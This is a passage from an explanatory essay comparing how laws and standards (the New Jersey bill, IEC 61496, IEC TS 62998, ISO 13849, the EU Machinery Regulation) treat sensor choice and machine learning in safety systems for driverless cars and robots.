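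The New Jersey bill combines a list of equipment with a performance requirement, but it does not define "sensing modality". The example car without lidar has cameras and radar, so it is one modality short, and it is unclear whether the manufacturer could make up the number with ultrasonic parking sensors. With a detection range of five metres, ultrasonic sensors alone could protect the car only up to 19 km/h. An official might reject them for a faster car because they could not help it avoid obstacles until it stopped. But if the two extra modalities only have to meet the performance requirement together, the radar might be enough to meet it, with the ultrasonic sensors making up the number.

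The bill also refers to a *failure* of the camera system. If officials read "failure" narrowly, the backup sensors would not have to handle insufficiencies such as glare or a misread image. The bill does not require separate software for each type of sensor, so a single neural network could process all three types of data and miss a pedestrian whom each sensor had recorded.

Before a company could remove the human driver, its vehicles would have to complete 50,000 miles (80,000 km) of testing without being at fault in a major incident. That is 1,667 hours at an assumed average of 30 mph. By the same rule of thumb as before, completing the test without such an incident would show with 95 per cent confidence only that they happen less than once in about 560 hours. Weast's figure for human drivers was one injury crash in 50,000 hours. The definitions of an incident differ, but the mileage test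 is too short to replace the evidence that a sensor requirement is meant to supply.

The bill's sponsor, Senator Andrew Zwicker, is a physicist. Electrek's *New bill would ban Tesla’s camera-only Robotaxi, not Waymo* reports that he proposed it after riding in a Waymo and describes it as a safety measure, not a rule against Tesla. An earlier version required a driver on board throughout the pilot, which a Waymo representative said would keep the company out of New Jersey for three years, according to Andrew Zwicker's *Hillsborough Lawmaker Introduces Bill to Establish Self-Driving Vehicle Pilot Program*.

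### The dispute over camera-only cars

Elon Musk defends Tesla's reliance on cameras by arguing that people drive using vision, so sufficiently good software should be able to do the same. Removing radar and lidar also lowers the cost of each car and makes it easier to build a large fleet, as ArenaEV notes. If a cheaper system were as safe, more people could benefit from it sooner.

Musk has also argued that extra sensors can reduce safety. In August 2025 he wrote that if radar or lidar disagrees with the cameras, the software has to choose between them. This is a real difficulty in any system with two channels and no third to break a tie. Using only cameras removes the disagreement but doesn't solve the problem, because the car then has no other sensor to reveal the cameras' errors.

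The comparison with people shows that light carries enough information for fairly safe driving in many conditions, but not that a particular camera records that information or a particular neural network extracts it. People also crash in fog and low sun, and a regulator may reasonably expect a driverless car to do better.

Waymo uses cameras, lidar and radar so that one type of sensor can compensate for another's weaknesses. This approach does not require as many sensors as possible. Waymo's sixth-generation system, introduced in 2024, reduced the cameras from 29 to 13 and the lidars from five to four, and kept six radars. ArenaEV reports that Waymo runs more than 3,500 driverless vehicles in 11 US metropolitan areas, while Tesla has only a handful of unsupervised ones. This is good evidence that Waymo's whole system can operate on a large scale, but it does not show how much lidar contributes,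 since the companies also differ in their software, maps and operations.

Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that camera-only systems are not ready to drive at all hours in difficult climates. He also warns that flaws can go unnoticed in a small fleet. Suppose a car meets a dangerous combination of glare and road layout once in 10 million kilometres, and each car drives 200 kilometres a day. A fleet of 100 cars would meet it about every 500 days, and a fleet of 10,000 about every five days. The same arithmetic applies to cars with lidar, though their rare problems may be different.

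The disagreement matters most in poor visibility. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's driving-assistance system after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. A pedestrian died in one of the crashes. The regulator wanted to establish whether the system could detect reduced visibility and respond properly, which is a better question than whether cameras are good or bad. Opening an investigation does not mean NHTSA has found the design defective, and a driver was supposed to be supervising in each case.

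Regulators could settle this with a behavioural rule, without requiring lidar. They could test cars in fog and glare at the speeds their manufacturers allow, and check that the cars slow down or stop when detection range falls. A camera-only car that passed would deserve the same treatment as any other. Until regulators have such tests, requiring several types of sensor offers some protection, though it also excludes a safe camera-only car if one exists.

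### Safety sensors for machines

For machinery, the IEC 61496 series of standards covers devices that detect people without contact and make a machine stop. One part sets general requirements, and others deal with particular technologies, including light curtains, laser scanners and camera-based devices.

This division makes sense because the devices fail in different ways. A shiny surface can reflect a light curtain's beam around a hand, so the receiver detects no interruption. A laser scanner has to detect dark clothing that returns very little light. A camera needs enough contrast between a person and the background. A separate part for each technology lets experts specify tests for these weaknesses instead of relying on each manufacturer to think of them.

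The output can nevertheless be sensor-agnostic. Many light curtains and laser scanners send a safety controller a pair of electrical signals that switch off when someone enters the protected area. The controller can stop the machine regardless of which device sent them. Factories have used this bare-verdict format, described earlier, for decades. An engineer replacing a curtain with a scanner may be able to keep the controller's logic, but has to use the new device's response time and detection capability to recalculate the safe distance.

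A new type of sensor fits less easily into a series organised by technology. IEC TS 62998 sets common requirements for safety-related sensors, including combinations of sensors and types without their own product standard. The manufacturer has to define what the sensor should detect and in which surroundings, then show how reliably it does so. The specification also provides for sensors to report confidence information with a measurement or decision. A safety layer could use this information to widen its margin when confidence is low, without identifying the sensor.

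A sensor that meets a common specification may still be hard to get approved. Under the EU's outgoing Machinery Directive, a manufacturer of person-detection devices could certify a product itself if the product fully followed recognised European standards covering the requirements. Otherwise, the manufacturer had to involve an outside body. An established technology with its own standard could therefore have a simpler route to market than a new one, even if the new sensor performed better.

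### What an ultrasonic sensor has to prove

In June 2026, *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* (Begg, 2026) reported that a new type of sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair, which uses sound to locate objects in three dimensions, had been certified. Designers of robots that share space with people can now consider an alternative to the usual laser scanner.

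To justify using such a sensor to protect people, a manufacturer needs evidence about the weaknesses of sensing with sound. Soft clothing may absorb part of a pulse, and a smooth slanted surface may reflect it away. Pulses from another robot may cause false detections. Temperature also affects the measured distance, which is why the cold-store robot placed a person 15 centimetres too far away. The manufacturer could correct for temperature, allow for the error in the declared accuracy, or exclude very cold places from the approved use.

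The electronics must also be reliable. ISO 13849, a standard for the parts of a machine's control system that perform safety functions, grades them by performance level. At level d, which robot makers often need, dangerous failures must occur less than once in a million hours. This limit mainly covers faults such as a broken circuit. A fully working sensor can still fail to detect a person. If a robot encounters ten people an hour and its sensor misses one person in 100,000, it will miss someone every 10,000 hours on average, 100 times as often as the limit for dangerous faults. A high performance level therefore needs to be accompanied by separate evidence about detection.

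With that evidence, the warehouse robot's manufacturer could use the certified range, response time and accuracy in its separation calculation. The certificate would cover the sensor but not the robot, and the manufacturer would still have to test the installed sensor because a bumper or a load could block part of its view.

### Machine learning in safety functions

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive and adds rules for machine learning. A notified body, which is an independent organisation authorised by a member state, must assess safety components and systems built into machinery if they perform safety functions using machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

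The condition depends on the software and applies to every sensor type. It would cover a camera system whose behaviour continued to evolve, but not a simple laser scanner with fixed rules. It is less clear whether the condition covers a neural network that stops learning before sale, since its developers used machine learning but the finished product no longer changes. Paul Newman, chief executive of the self-driving company Oxa, takes a broad view. He told Browning (2026), in *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety*, that machinery relying on machine learning for safety "can no longer be self-declared" by its manufacturer.

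Oxa has already obtained a certificate for a driverless terminal tractor, a vehicle that tows goods around ports and logistics yards. The German testing company TÜV SÜD assessed its perception, collision avoidance and cybersecurity under the new regulation. TÜV SÜD says this is the first machine it has certified in which AI performs safety functions.

The tractor runs on Oxa NexSys, a package of sensors, computers, driving software and fleet-management tools. Oxa says that manufacturers can build the package into new vehicles or add it to existing ones, and that other vehicle types will follow during 2027. The announcement is encouraging for companies that want to use neural networks in safety functions, but it does not show that the software is sensor-agnostic. Browning's article does not identify the sensors, and the certificate applies to the tractor. Another vehicle with the same package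 could have different blind spots and longer stopping distances.

Under the Machinery Regulation, a physical or digital change made after sale may count as a substantial modification if the original manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes new protective measures necessary. Whoever makes the change then takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. If the warehouse owner replaced the robot's lidar with a depth camera, they might therefore have to assess the robot's conformity again. The manufacturer could avoid this by planning for both sensors and including them in its original assessment.

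### Which rules suit a sensor-agnostic layer?

| Rule | Sensor types specified? | What a change of sensor requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No | Notification and further assessment |
| US braking standard | No | The manufacturer ensures the car still complies |
| New Jersey bill | Camera and two others | The car keeps three types |
| IEC 61496 | Separate parts for several technologies | The new device meets the relevant part |
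| IEC TS 62998 | No | The manufacturer justifies the new sensor's performance |

Behavioural rules give engineers the most freedom to choose sensors. The US standard requires the least paperwork when a sensor changes, but it covers only emergency braking. The EU regulation covers the whole driving task and requires much stronger evidence. In both cases, compliance applies to a vehicle, not to a safety layer sold separately.

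Machinery rules make the safety layer itself easier to reuse. A supplier can certify a safety controller as a component, and a robot builder can connect it to a certified sensor with a declared response time and detection capability. This arrangement comes closest to what a sensor-agnostic design needs. It works because many machines have a simple safe response and the builder can often control the surroundings. Certifying a car's radar in the same way would be much harder, since its performance depends on traffic, weather and the software that processes its echoes.

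A behavioural test can miss a sensor weakness that does not appear in the chosen scenarios. Certifying the sensor does not rule out problems that appear only after installation. For example, a certified laser scanner mounted at shin height will not stop the warehouse robot from hitting a load at chest height. A behavioural test would reveal this problem if its scenarios included such a load.

A fixed list of sensor types is the least suitable rule for a sensor-agnostic layer, because it can exclude a design that performs well and accept one whose sensors all feed the same faulty software. Legislators who want protection against shared failures could instead require the car to stop safely when any one sensing channel fails, even if that channel keeps sending plausible but wrong data. Manufacturers could then choose which sensors to use to meet the requirement, but would have to show which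 failures the remaining channels can detect.
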